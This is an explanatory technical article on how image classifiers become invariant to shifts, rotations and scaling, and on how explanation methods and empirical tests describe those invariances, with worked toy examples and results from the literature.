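# Global invariances of image classifiers and how explanation methods describe them

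## Invariance, and the difference between explaining a model and explaining a prediction

An image classifier is a program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which pass the image through a series of arithmetic stages (layers) whose settings come from training on labelled examples. A classifier is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to an image does not change the classifier's output. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so ideally the classifier would return the same answer for both versions.

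It is hard to tell from a network's settings whether it has such an invariance. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of such programs understandable to people, offers many tools, but the best-known ones for images explain one output on one image, while an invariance concerns many images at once. This difference causes a good deal of confusion, and clearing it up requires some definitions.

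### Groups and orbits

A transformation is a rule that turns one image into another, such as shifting it one pixel to the right, rotating it by 90 degrees, or enlarging it by a tenth. The mathematics is simplest when the transformations form a group. This means that applying any two in succession gives a transformation that is also in the set, one member (the identity) leaves the image unchanged, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Composition must also be associative, meaning that the bracketing of a chain of transformations makes no difference. Rotations of the plane about a point form a group. Rotating by 30 degrees and then by 40 is the same as rotating by 70, and rotating by minus 30 degrees undoes a rotation by 30. Shifts of an infinite plane also form a group.

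The notation gx means the image x after the transformation g. The orbit of x is the set of all images gx that the group can produce from it. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a handwritten 4 from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of digits. The 4's orbit under rotation is the same 4 at every angle.

A classifier f is invariant to the group if f(gx) = f(x) for every image x and every g in the group. This means f is constant along each orbit, though it may differ between orbits. Equivariance is the more general property f(gx) = g f(x), where the output transforms with the input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) illustrates both properties with a picture of a cat. If the cat moves one pixel to the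 right, the probability of "cat" should not change, but a mask of the cat's pixels should move with it.

The g on the right-hand side acts on outputs and may be a different operation from the g on the left. If the output is a field of arrows showing motion, for example, rotating the image must both move and turn each arrow. Invariance is the special case in which the g on the right leaves the output unchanged.

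### Why real images fit only roughly

Shifting a photograph one pixel to the right pushes a column of pixels off the edge and leaves an empty column on the left. With wrap-around, the lost column fills the empty one, so the shift only rearranges the pixel values and the group conditions hold exactly. However, no camera wraps images this way. If we fill the empty column with black instead, shifting back does not restore the lost column.

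*REViT* (2026) illustrates that rotating an image by 90 degrees moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel's place, but rotating it by 45 degrees moves most of them in between, so software has to interpolate, or mix neighbouring values. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) point out in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that the network then receives a slightly damaged image, so a change in its output may be caused by that damage rather than by the rotation. They measured the damage without a network, comparing 128 MNIST images with their own rotated copies by a similarity score that ignores any pure rearrangement of pixels. The shortfall from perfect similarity was exactly zero at quarter turns and about 0.0001 at the other angles they tried, and it vanished on a finer grid. They also show that this score is poor at detecting the information that interpolation destroys, so the true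 damage is larger than the figure suggests.

Rotating an image in software also leaves traces. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) describes networks that predict how far an image has been rotated, and the training procedure has to remove several of these traces. Black corners reveal the angle directly, so the procedure crops them out. JPEG compression leaves a faint grid that rotates with the image, so the procedure compresses each image again after rotating it. A classifier that does worse on rotated test images may be reacting to such traces, which a tilted camera would not produce.

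Of the common image transformations, scaling fits the definition of a group least well, because it often cannot be undone. Enlarging an image in a frame of fixed size pushes the outer pixels over the edge, and shrinking the result does not bring them back. Shrinking also loses information. *Deep Scale-spaces* (Worrall and Welling, 2019) shows that keeping only every eighth pixel of a photograph turns fine detail into false coarse patterns, a distortion called aliasing. Blurring the image first prevents aliasing but permanently removes detail. Resizing therefore gives only a semigroup, a set of transformations that can be chained together but not necessarily undone.

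When the transformations form a group, either an image or its transformed copy could have been the original. This isn't true of one-way changes such as shrinking, so evidence that a classifier's output stays the same when an image is halved in size is not evidence that it stays the same when the image is doubled. Full invariance to shrinking also makes no sense, because any photograph shrunk far enough becomes a single pixel of its average brightness, and a classifier invariant to every degree of shrinking could therefore depend only on average brightness.

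### Which output stays the same

"The output" can refer to any of several stages of a network's computation. A network first computes internal representations (the numbers, or activations, in each layer), then a raw score, or logit, for each class, then probabilities, and finally a label, which is the class with the highest probability. Invariance at an early stage carries through to all the later ones. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a network split into a feature extractor and the classifier on top of it. It also proves that the converse is false, because the whole network can be invariant even when neither part is.

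Suppose a classifier's logits for cat and dog are 5 and 2 on one image and 6 and 3 on its rotated copy. The probabilities are the same for both images because they depend only on the differences between logits. If the probability of "cat" instead dropped from 0.99 to 0.51, the label would still be "cat".

Which level matters depends on the purpose. Someone reusing the feature extractor for a new task cares about the representation, since an invariance that arises only in the discarded top part of the network will not transfer. For a finished classifier, most people look at labels or probabilities, but comparing probabilities can mislead. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) notes that the distance between two sets of probabilities can be small because the classifier is equally unsure about both images. It proposes a score that gives credit for agreement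 on the class only to the extent that the classifier is also confident.

### Invariance and insensitivity

A classifier that outputs "cat" for every image satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g, but it is useless. Real networks can come close to this. Kvinge and colleagues found that the probabilities from untrained networks with random weights were more stable under rotation than those from trained ones, probably because the untrained networks hardly respond to their input at all. A high invariance score therefore means little until one has checked that the output changes when the content changes.

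*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes a less extreme version of the same fault. The networks it describes are too insensitive to task-relevant changes, so one can alter an image until it shows something else without changing the classifier's output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats this failure as complementary to the more familiar one, in which a tiny, meaningless perturbation flips the output.

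Whether an invariance is desirable thus depends on the task as well as the network. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three cases, which it illustrates by rotating digits 180 degrees. Invariance to this rotation is correct for a 0, which is still a 0 upside down, and incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for a 4, because upside-down 4s do not occur in the data, so the data neither support nor contradict the invariance.

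They also calculate the minimum error that an incorrect invariance causes. An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so it makes the fewest errors by choosing the label that covers most of the data there. It misclassifies the rest. In one of their examples, a transformation swaps two images that have different labels and occur with probability 0.4 and 0.3, so no invariant classifier can have an error rate below 0.3.

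### What one prediction can reveal

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), a review of more than 50 earlier surveys, distinguishes local from global explanations. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as why a model classified a particular image as a car. A global explanation accounts for the model as a whole or, in practice, for its behaviour over a class or distribution of images.

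A saliency map is a local explanation that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to the prediction. A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space, learned from examples, that represents a human concept such as stripes. Researchers use concept vectors mainly for global explanations. *ConEx* (2026) still divides the field into pixel-level saliency and global concept-based techniques, then tries to combine them.

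An invariance concerns how outputs compare across an orbit, while a local explanation covers only one point on it. For example, take images of four pixels in a row, with shifts that wrap around. The four possible shifts (by zero, one, two or three places) form a group. Classifier A outputs the largest pixel value, and classifier B outputs the value of the first pixel. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which lists how fast the output rises as each pixel brightens. Along the orbit of (1,0,0,0), the two classifiers give the following.

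| Image | Output of A | Output of B | Gradient of A | Gradient of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 1 | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) |
| (0,1,0,0) | 1 | 0 | (0,1,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) |
| (0,0,1,0) | 1 | 0 | (0,0,1,0) | (1,0,0,0) |
| (0,0,0,1) | 1 | 0 | (0,0,0,1) | (1,0,0,0) |

A, unlike B, is invariant to every shift, because moving the pixels around never changes the largest value. Yet at (1,0,0,0) they have the same output and the same gradient, so someone who sees only the explanation for that input cannot tell which classifier it came from. The map puts all its weight on the first pixel, which could lead a reader to conclude that position matters, and this is true only of B.

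A and B are the same function on every image whose first pixel is the largest, so no saliency method based on small changes around (1,0,0,0) can distinguish them. Blackening one pixel at a time also gives identical results for both. Integrated Gradients, a popular method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the image being explained, gives identical results too if the baseline is all black.

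The toy case has a general theorem behind it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline) and linear (if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function). Integrated Gradients and the widely used SHAP have both properties. The paper proves that in any reasonably rich class of models, including neural networks, infinitely many pairs of models have the same scores at an image but behave arbitrarily differently when one feature changes. A user who relies on the scores alone therefore cannot be sure of predicting that behaviour better than by random guessing. The theorem does not cover invariance directly, because it concerns changes to a single feature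 and a shift changes many pixels together. But there is little reason to expect a method that fails on the easier question to settle the harder one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which behaviour is of interest, then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs.

The gradient columns in the table differ from the second row on, so a user who computed a map for every shifted image would find the difference between the two classifiers. But computing those maps requires running both classifiers on the whole orbit, and the outputs alone already show that difference.

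Collecting explanations over many images is also not enough if the images don't show how the models differ. Suppose the first pixel is the brightest in every photograph in a data set. A and B then agree on all the photographs, and a global explanation drawn from that data set would be the same for both. The two models behave differently on shifted copies of the photographs, but the data set does not contain any.

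A local explanation can sometimes refute an invariance. For a continuous transformation such as rotation, a very small turn moves the image in a specific direction in pixel space. If the gradient shows that the output rises in that direction, the output is not constant across rotated versions of the image. If the gradient shows no change at one angle, the output may still change at other angles.

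### The parts of an invariance claim

The claim that a classifier is rotation-invariant is too vague to test unless it specifies the transformation, its range, the images, the output compared and the tolerance. A testable claim could be that rotating an upright MNIST test digit by up to 30 degrees in either direction, with bilinear interpolation and black corners, changes the probability of the predicted class by no more than 0.05.

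A claim of invariance has to specify the transformation exactly, even in the toy example. Classifier A is invariant to shifts that wrap around, but not to shifts that fill the gap with black. Shifting (1,0,0,0) one place to the left with a black fill gives (0,0,0,0), on which A outputs 0.

A claim of rotation invariance needs to state the range of angles it covers, because a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (Romero and Lohit, 2021) tested networks on 6s from MNIST rotated all round the circle, where the correct label was "six" for turns of up to 90 degrees either way and "nine" for the rest. A network with full rotation equivariance built in got 50 percent right, as the argument of Wang and colleagues implies, since each label covers half of every orbit. A network that could learn its own range got 100 percent. *Manitest* (2015) instead measures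 the range, defining the invariance of a classifier at an image as the size of the smallest transformation that changes its decision.

A claim that a classifier is invariant to a limited range of transformations must also limit the images it covers. Rotations of up to 90 degrees are not a group, because two turns of 60 degrees make 120. If the output stayed the same for every turn of up to 90 degrees and for every image, including images already turned, then two turns of 90 degrees would take a 6 to a 9 without changing the output. The claim therefore has to start from upright digits. It may also have to name the digits, because the right range differs between them. In *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (2024), a 6 should count as a 6 only within 90 degrees of upright, whereas a 7 should count as a 7 at any angle. A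 careless choice of images can make any classifier look invariant. Even classifier B gives the same output for every wrap-around shift of a uniformly grey image, because the shift leaves the image unchanged.

If the claim does not specify which output is invariant, a reader may assume that the probabilities are stable when only the labels are. The drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.51 does not change the label, but a hospital system that refers every case below 0.9 to a doctor would refer only the second image.

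An invariance claim without a tolerance is either trivially false, because interpolation alone shifts the probabilities slightly, or too vague to refute. It must also be clear whether the tolerance limits the average change or the worst one. Zhao and colleagues plot a model's error at each point of the orbit because an average can hide large errors at some points. For example, if a classifier's probability stays at 1 for 35 of 36 test angles and drops to 0 at the last, the average change is below 0.03, which is within a limit of 0.05.

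## How architecture and training data make a classifier invariant

Some invariances follow from a network's architecture, its fixed sequence of operations, while others depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An architectural invariance is stronger because, as *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) explains, it holds exactly for any weights. Data augmentation, training on randomly transformed copies of the training images, only encourages invariance on images like those in the training set.

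Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image classifiers, have a reputation for built-in invariance to shifts. Most of them don't have it.

### From convolution to class scores

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position, producing a feature map. Because the filter has the same weights everywhere, moving the image one pixel to the right moves the feature map one pixel to the right, at least away from the borders. Convolution is therefore equivariant to whole-pixel shifts, but not invariant to them. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn to Be*, attribute much of these networks' reputation for translation invariance to people confusing the two properties.

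A later stage has to discard the position to make the classifier invariant. Global average pooling does this by replacing each feature map with its mean, which does not depend on where in the map the large values are. The older alternative, flattening, joins the values of all the maps into one long list and gives each value its own weight. The network then applies different weights to a cat's ear at the top left than to the same ear at the bottom right, and only training can make the results agree.

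Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, compared the two designs in VGG-16, a 2014 convolutional network that flattens. They used 160 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and shifted the test images by up to 50 pixels in each direction, filling the gaps with repeated copies of the image. Compared with centred images, shifted images lowered the flattening network's accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points. The drop was 6 points when global average pooling replaced the dense layers at the end, and 5 points when the network pooled at several depths. Averaged over all shifts, the network that pooled at several depths was almost as accurate as the original (63.6 against 64 percent), which implies that it was less accurate on centred images.

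A network made only of convolutions and global average pooling would be exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts if images wrapped around at the edges. Real networks also have borders and downsampling, which can break this exact invariance.

### Borders reveal position

A filter three pixels wide extends past the edge of the image when it is centred on the outermost pixel, so most networks surround the image with zeros. With this padding, a filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours turns the image (1,0,0,0) into (1,1,0,0), whose mean is 0.5. Shifting the image one place gives (0,1,0,0), which the filter turns into (1,1,1,0), whose mean is 0.75. Even after global average pooling, the result therefore depends on whether the bright pixel touches the edge.

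Wrap-around padding would give 0.75 both times. Full convolution, which pads each side with two zeros instead of one, is another remedy because every filter weight is applied to every pixel. The output then has six values, which add up to 3 wherever the bright pixel is. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) studies full convolution and reports that removing the position signal at the borders improves both equivariance and invariance.

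Larger networks can use the same signal. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), which concerns networks that generate images, describes how a patch containing many zeros reveals its distance from the border. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that padding with zeros adds more position information than padding with reflected, repeated or wrapped-around pixels. Global average pooling does not remove all of this information. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), networks encode position channel by channel (each channel is one feature map). Averaging a map discards the location of its activity, but if some maps are active mainly for objects on the left, their averages still reveal which side the object is on.

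### Downsampling and aliasing

Networks shrink their feature maps with depth, usually by keeping only every second value in each direction. Max-pooling, a common way to do this, divides the map into blocks and keeps the largest value in each. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses a short signal to show how max-pooling breaks shift equivariance and how blurring before the shrinking step reduces the problem. The table follows the signal through both versions, assuming that it wraps around at the ends.

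| Step | Original | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| **Plain:** maximum of each pair | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 |
| **Blurred:** maximum at every position | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Blur with weights (1, 2, 1)/4 | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 | 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5 |
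| Keep every second value | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 |

In the plain version, shifting the input by one pixel doubles the sum, so global average pooling cannot make the output invariant to the shift. The cause is aliasing, because keeping every second value gives a different result depending on where the count starts. The problem comes from discarding half the values, not from taking the maximum, since the maxima move with the input if the network takes them at every position.

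Blurring makes the two sums equal for other signals too. Each blurred value is half the original value at that position plus a quarter of each neighbour. The blurred values at even positions therefore add up to half the original even total plus half the original odd total, and so do those at odd positions. The sum is the same whichever set the network keeps.

However, the two rows of kept values still differ, and a later layer can make their sums differ too. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.75 from each value and replaces negative results with zero, a standard operation in these networks. The original gives 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the shifted copy gives only zeros. Blurring thus brings a network closer to invariance but doesn't make it exactly invariant.

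A shift of two pixels does no harm even in the plain version, because the pairs line up again. Zhang calls this periodic equivariance. Each further halving of the resolution doubles the period, so after the five pooling layers of a VGG network, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are safe. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues saw the same pattern in small digit classifiers with global average pooling. With pooling blocks of two, three or four pixels, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the block size.

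Zhang also measured how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted copies of an image. The following figures are for a VGG network with the widest blur tested (seven pixels) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training | Plain max-pooling | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Without shifted copies | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| With shifted copies | 96.6% | 98.8% |

On this data set, either the architecture or the training data could supply most of the missing consistency. Consistency rose less on ImageNet, by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points for ResNet-50, a deeper and more modern network. The network's accuracy also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information.

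More recent work seeks exact shift invariance. One approach, which *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reviews, chooses which grid of values to keep based on the signal. The same paper notes that better downsampling is not enough, because nonlinear operations also cause aliasing. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still describes strict, guaranteed shift invariance as an open challenge, and proposes a downsampling method with a proof that each layer is exactly shift-invariant.

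### Building in rotation

Ordinary convolution applies each filter at every position. Group-equivariant convolution also applies it in every orientation from a chosen group, usually the four quarter turns, so each filter produces four feature maps. Rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates these maps and cycles their order. Taking the maximum over the four maps and then averaging over positions therefore gives a result invariant to quarter turns. An ordinary network would have to learn each rotated copy of a filter separately.

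This guarantee is easy to lose. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, consider a pooling layer that covers an image five pixels wide with blocks of two. The blocks start from the top left and leave the last column and the last row uncovered. If we rotate the image by 90 degrees, the uncovered strips fall on different parts of the picture, so the layer computes its output from different pixels. To prevent this, every layer must satisfy

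(i − k) mod s = 0,

where i is the width of the layer's input, k the width of the filter or block, and s the stride, or step between neighbouring positions. With k = 3 and s = 2, an input 33 pixels wide satisfies the condition and one 32 pixels wide does not. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small group-equivariant network to distinguish an image from its own rotated copy. It succeeded perfectly at 32 pixels and failed at 33.

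A network that violates the condition can become less equivariant during training, even when the task does not require it. In one such group-equivariant ResNet-18, the equivariance error in the last stage grew during training on ImageNet until it exceeded the error with random weights. The same happened on microscope images of tissue, which have no natural upright position. The effect on ImageNet accuracy was large but appeared only on rotated images.

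| Network | Upright test images | Mean over the four quarter turns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 70.00% | 48.10% |
| Approximately equivariant | 72.48% | 60.01% |
| Exactly equivariant | 72.55% | 72.55% |

An ordinary test on upright photographs would not distinguish the last two networks. Exactness can also lower accuracy. On upright CIFAR-10 images, the approximate network scored 94.8 percent and the exact one 93.4 percent.

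When the group is small, a simpler way to get exact invariance is to run any classifier on every transformed copy of the image and average the outputs. For quarter-turn rotations there are four copies, and rotating the input only changes their order, so the average stays the same. In the small-network experiments of *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate*, training-time augmentation alone missed the accuracy target on all but the smallest problems. With this averaging added at test time, the augmented networks matched the equivariant ones.

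*Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) reports a similar gap for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained from scratch on nine data sets. Building in invariance to quarter turns made the network 13 percentage points more accurate than rotation augmentation did, and the augmentation lowered the standard network's accuracy by 7.7 points. The most accurate version was equivariant but not fully invariant. It passed information about orientation to the final layer and gained a further 5 points, probably because orientation helps to identify many objects, as it distinguishes a 6 from a 9. The equivariant network's advantage over the standard one shrank as the training sets grew, so these results may not apply to models trained on very large collections.

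### Patches and positions in vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers. They cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then update each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. Attention by itself does not depend on the tokens' order, so shuffling the tokens would only shuffle the results. The model therefore needs a positional encoding, which records where each patch came from.

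Vision transformers cut the image into patches and add positional encodings, and both steps interfere with shift invariance. Cutting the image into patches is a severe form of downsampling, since a shift of less than a patch width changes the content of nearly every token. A shift of exactly one patch keeps the contents intact but pairs them with different positional encodings. In *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had to redesign the patch step, the attention, the positional encodings and the layers that change resolution to make a transformer exactly equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. For quarter turns, for instance, the four positions that rotation maps to one another share a single encoding.

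Positional encodings can leave a lot of information about position in a model's output. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) examined DINOv2 and DINOv3, encoders trained without labels whose features people often use in place of a purpose-built classifier. They used 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same throughout and have no preferred direction. They fitted a linear formula that predicts a patch's coordinates from its features, using about 2.5 percent of the patches in an image, and tested it on the rest. The score, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and should be about 0 if the features depend only on what a patch shows.

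| Model | Training | R² |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | without labels | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 (small) | without labels | 0.86 |
| CLIP | supervised, with captions | 0.12 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet | supervised, with class labels | 0.07 |

On images of random noise, DINOv2 scored 0.89 and DINOv3 scored 0.98. *INSID3* (2026) provides separate evidence that the bias is stronger in DINOv3. Removing the positional component from the features substantially improved DINOv3's ability to match corresponding parts of objects in different photographs, but improved DINOv2's by at most 0.3 points.

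The type of encoding does not explain the difference between models. DINOv3 uses rotary encodings, which express only the relative positions of patches, and so does EVA02, a supervised model that scored 0.09. Pawlowsky and colleagues suspect that training without labels preserves positional information, but have not explained why. They replaced DINOv2's encoding with one that weakens attention between distant patches, then briefly retrained the model. This largely removed the bias (R² fell to −0.06), while performance on standard segmentation tasks (labelling each pixel) stayed about the same.

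These scores describe the features of individual patches. A classifier built on those features may ignore the positional information in them, but it may also learn to use it, especially if it is trained on few examples. When Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a pixel classifier on a handful of labelled spots in images of battery materials, the version using DINOv2 features failed to find some materials in the centre or at the bottom of the image.

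### What training contributes

In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) found a vision transformer to be more shift-invariant than a convolutional network. Architecture alone would suggest the opposite, and *Alias-Free ViT* describes transformers as even more sensitive to shifts than convolutional networks. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 and a large vision transformer, each with random weights and after training on ImageNet, and added a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation. Their score compares how far a transformation moves an image's representation in the second-to-last layer with the typical distance between the representations of two different images. A score of 1 means perfect invariance.

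Training raised invariance to shifts in both architectures. The transformer ended slightly ahead, but the networks also differed greatly in size, so its lead may not be due to its design. Augmentation added only a little invariance to shifts and hardly any to changes of scale. Bouchacourt and colleagues therefore concluded that the invariance came mainly from the ImageNet photographs themselves, which already show objects in many positions and sizes.

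An augmentation can improve a classifier's accuracy considerably without adding much measured invariance. Randomly shifting the training images by up to 30 percent raised the ResNet's accuracy from 63.5 to 69.1 percent, close to the 70.1 percent from the standard recipe of random crops and rescaling.

Training also reduced invariance to rotation and shear. This fits the finding of Kvinge and colleagues that untrained networks respond less to rotation, and it makes sense for photographs, where most objects have a usual way up. Bouchacourt and colleagues searched for transformations that make two images of the same class more alike. The best transformation for a class changed appearance, such as colour, in 78 percent of cases and geometry in 22 percent. Fabrics such as velvet and wool were an exception, because rotation ranked highest for them. During training, invariance tended to increase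 for the transformations that ranked high in this search.

A network can learn shift invariance from one set of images and apply it to new objects that it was trained on in only one position. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on small images placed at the left edge of a large black canvas, then tested them on the same images across the whole canvas. VGG-16 starting from random weights recognised 5 percent of handwritten letters, close to the 3.8 percent expected from guessing. The same network pretrained on ImageNet recognised 84 percent, although it too had been trained on the letters only at the left edge.

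A network can learn to recognise objects at new positions without training on photographs. One network that first learned letters at random positions, and then digits at one position, recognised 97 percent of the digits across the canvas. But each letter had to appear at many positions. When Biscione and Bowers confined each pair of letters to its own ninth of the canvas, the network recognised each letter only in that area, even though letters had appeared everywhere on the canvas during training.

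Further training could also weaken learned translation invariance. Networks that had reached at least 95 percent accuracy on images of 3D objects all over the canvas dropped to about 80 percent after further training on the same objects at one location. Architecture had mixed effects. With global average pooling, an untrained VGG-16 reached 98 percent accuracy across the canvas, but an untrained ResNet-50, which also uses global average pooling, did poorly. Its accuracy varied across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern, which suggests that downsampling was the cause.

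Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, tested how specific learned invariances are. They pasted photographs of objects onto backgrounds and trained a separate network for each of 18 transformations, including rotation, blur and colour changes. Their sensitivity score is the distance between a network's representations of two differently transformed copies of an image, divided by the average distance between its representations of any two images. A lower score means the network is more invariant.

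| Transformation tested | Training-type images | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Others | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Any, for a network trained without transformations | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Learning one invariance gave almost no general robustness. On the original kind of image, classifiers were as sensitive to other transformations as those trained without any augmentation. Much of the specific invariance was lost on real photographs, though some remained. *SEIS* (2026) found that training with geometric transformations raised a measure of equivariance inside the network from about 0.45 to 0.62, so such training can preserve information about a transformation as well as suppress it.

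Networks also become invariant to things that nobody intended them to ignore. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs, a task to which the objects were irrelevant. They then froze the network's representation and trained a new final layer to identify the ten kinds of object. The new layer identified 15 percent correctly, barely better than guessing. A layer trained on a representation learned from the same photographs without pasted objects identified 56 percent correctly.

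## Testing invariance by comparing outputs on transformed images

The most direct way to test a trained classifier for an invariance is to transform some images and compare the classifier's outputs on the original and transformed versions. This doesn't require access to the network's weights, so it also works for models available only as an online service. But the same network can look stable or fragile depending on several choices the tester makes.

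### The procedure

A test of rotation invariance has the following steps, and tests of other transformations work the same way.

1. Choose the transformation, its range (say, up to 30 degrees either way) and the angles to try.
2. Draw images at random from the population that the invariance claim covers.
3. Decide how to fill the empty corners and how to interpolate between pixels.
4. Run the classifier on each original and each rotated copy.
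5. Compare each pair of outputs using a measure chosen in advance.
6. Summarise the comparisons over angles and images, as an average, a worst case or both.

It also helps to compare outputs for unrelated images, because a classifier that hardly responds to its input would pass the test.

The measured rate of label changes can vary severalfold depending on how a test handles the image borders. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed 1,000 random ImageNet photographs to each of six convolutional networks and recorded how often shifting or enlarging the image by one pixel changed the network's label. In the first version of the test, they cut a square out of a photograph, resized it to fit the network, and then moved the square one pixel diagonally, so a thin strip of the scene left the frame at one edge and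 another entered at the opposite edge. In the second, they shrank the whole photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black canvas and moved it there. This kept the whole picture in view but gave it an unusual border. The third version replaced the black with a blend of nearby colours, and the fourth kept the picture in place but enlarged it by one pixel. The table gives the share of labels that changed in the first two versions for three of the networks.

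| Version | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the cropped square | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Moving a small picture on black | 18% | 20% | 19% |

Another trained copy of ResNet-50, from a different software library, changed its label 14 and 29 percent of the time.

Picture size seems to explain much of the gap between the two rows. When Azulay and Weiss placed larger pictures on the canvas, close to the network's input size, the label changed only about 10 percent of the time. So a tester who shrinks pictures to avoid losing anything at the edges is also testing the network on object sizes that were rare in its training data.

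### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is label agreement, the share of pairs in which the classifier gives both images the same label. It doesn't require the correct labels, unlike accuracy drop, which is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the transformed copies.

Effective invariance, the confidence-weighted score from *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, is zero if the classifier predicts different labels for the original and transformed images. If the labels agree, the score is the square root of the product of the two predicted-class probabilities.

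Divergence compares all the probabilities instead of only the highest. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of class i for the original image and qᵢ its probability for the transformed copy. D is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. One variant, which *SEIS* mentions, compares each output with the average over the whole orbit.

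The next table applies these measures to a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, on pictures of cats.

| Probability of "cat", original → copy | Same label? | Correct on | Effective invariance | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.51 | yes | both | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | no | original only | 0 | 0.0008 |
| 0.51 → 0.51 | yes | both | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.01 → 0.01 | yes | neither | 0.99 | 0 |

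The first two rows show that label agreement and divergence can rank two cases in opposite order. In the third row the output does not change, yet effective invariance is only 0.51 because the classifier's confidence is low. In the last row the classifier misclassifies both images with high confidence, which no measure of invariance penalises.

Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the top class changed, because the label changes could have come entirely from images on which two classes were nearly tied. For the first copy of ResNet-50, with small pictures on a black background, the probability changed by 0.086 on average, which is too much for near-ties alone to explain.

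Accuracy drop is the easiest of these measures to misread. If rotation makes ten correct predictions wrong and ten wrong predictions correct, accuracy stays the same although 20 predicted labels have changed. The drop can also be negative, which means that accuracy is higher on the transformed images. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained an ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted photographs. It correctly classified 66.0 percent of ordinary test photographs and 68.6 percent of randomly transformed ones.

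### The choice of images

The rate of label changes also depends on the test images. Azulay and Weiss scored how typical each photograph was by its similarity to the ten training images most like it. Moving the cropped square by one pixel almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical ones. ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers are nearly all centred close-ups of the face, so a test on similar pictures gives little evidence about how a classifier handles a terrier at the far end of a garden.

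The networks with blurring that Zhang designed to resist shifts also had this weakness. Their labels still changed about 15 percent of the time for small pictures on a black background, and up to 20 percent of the time for atypical photographs.

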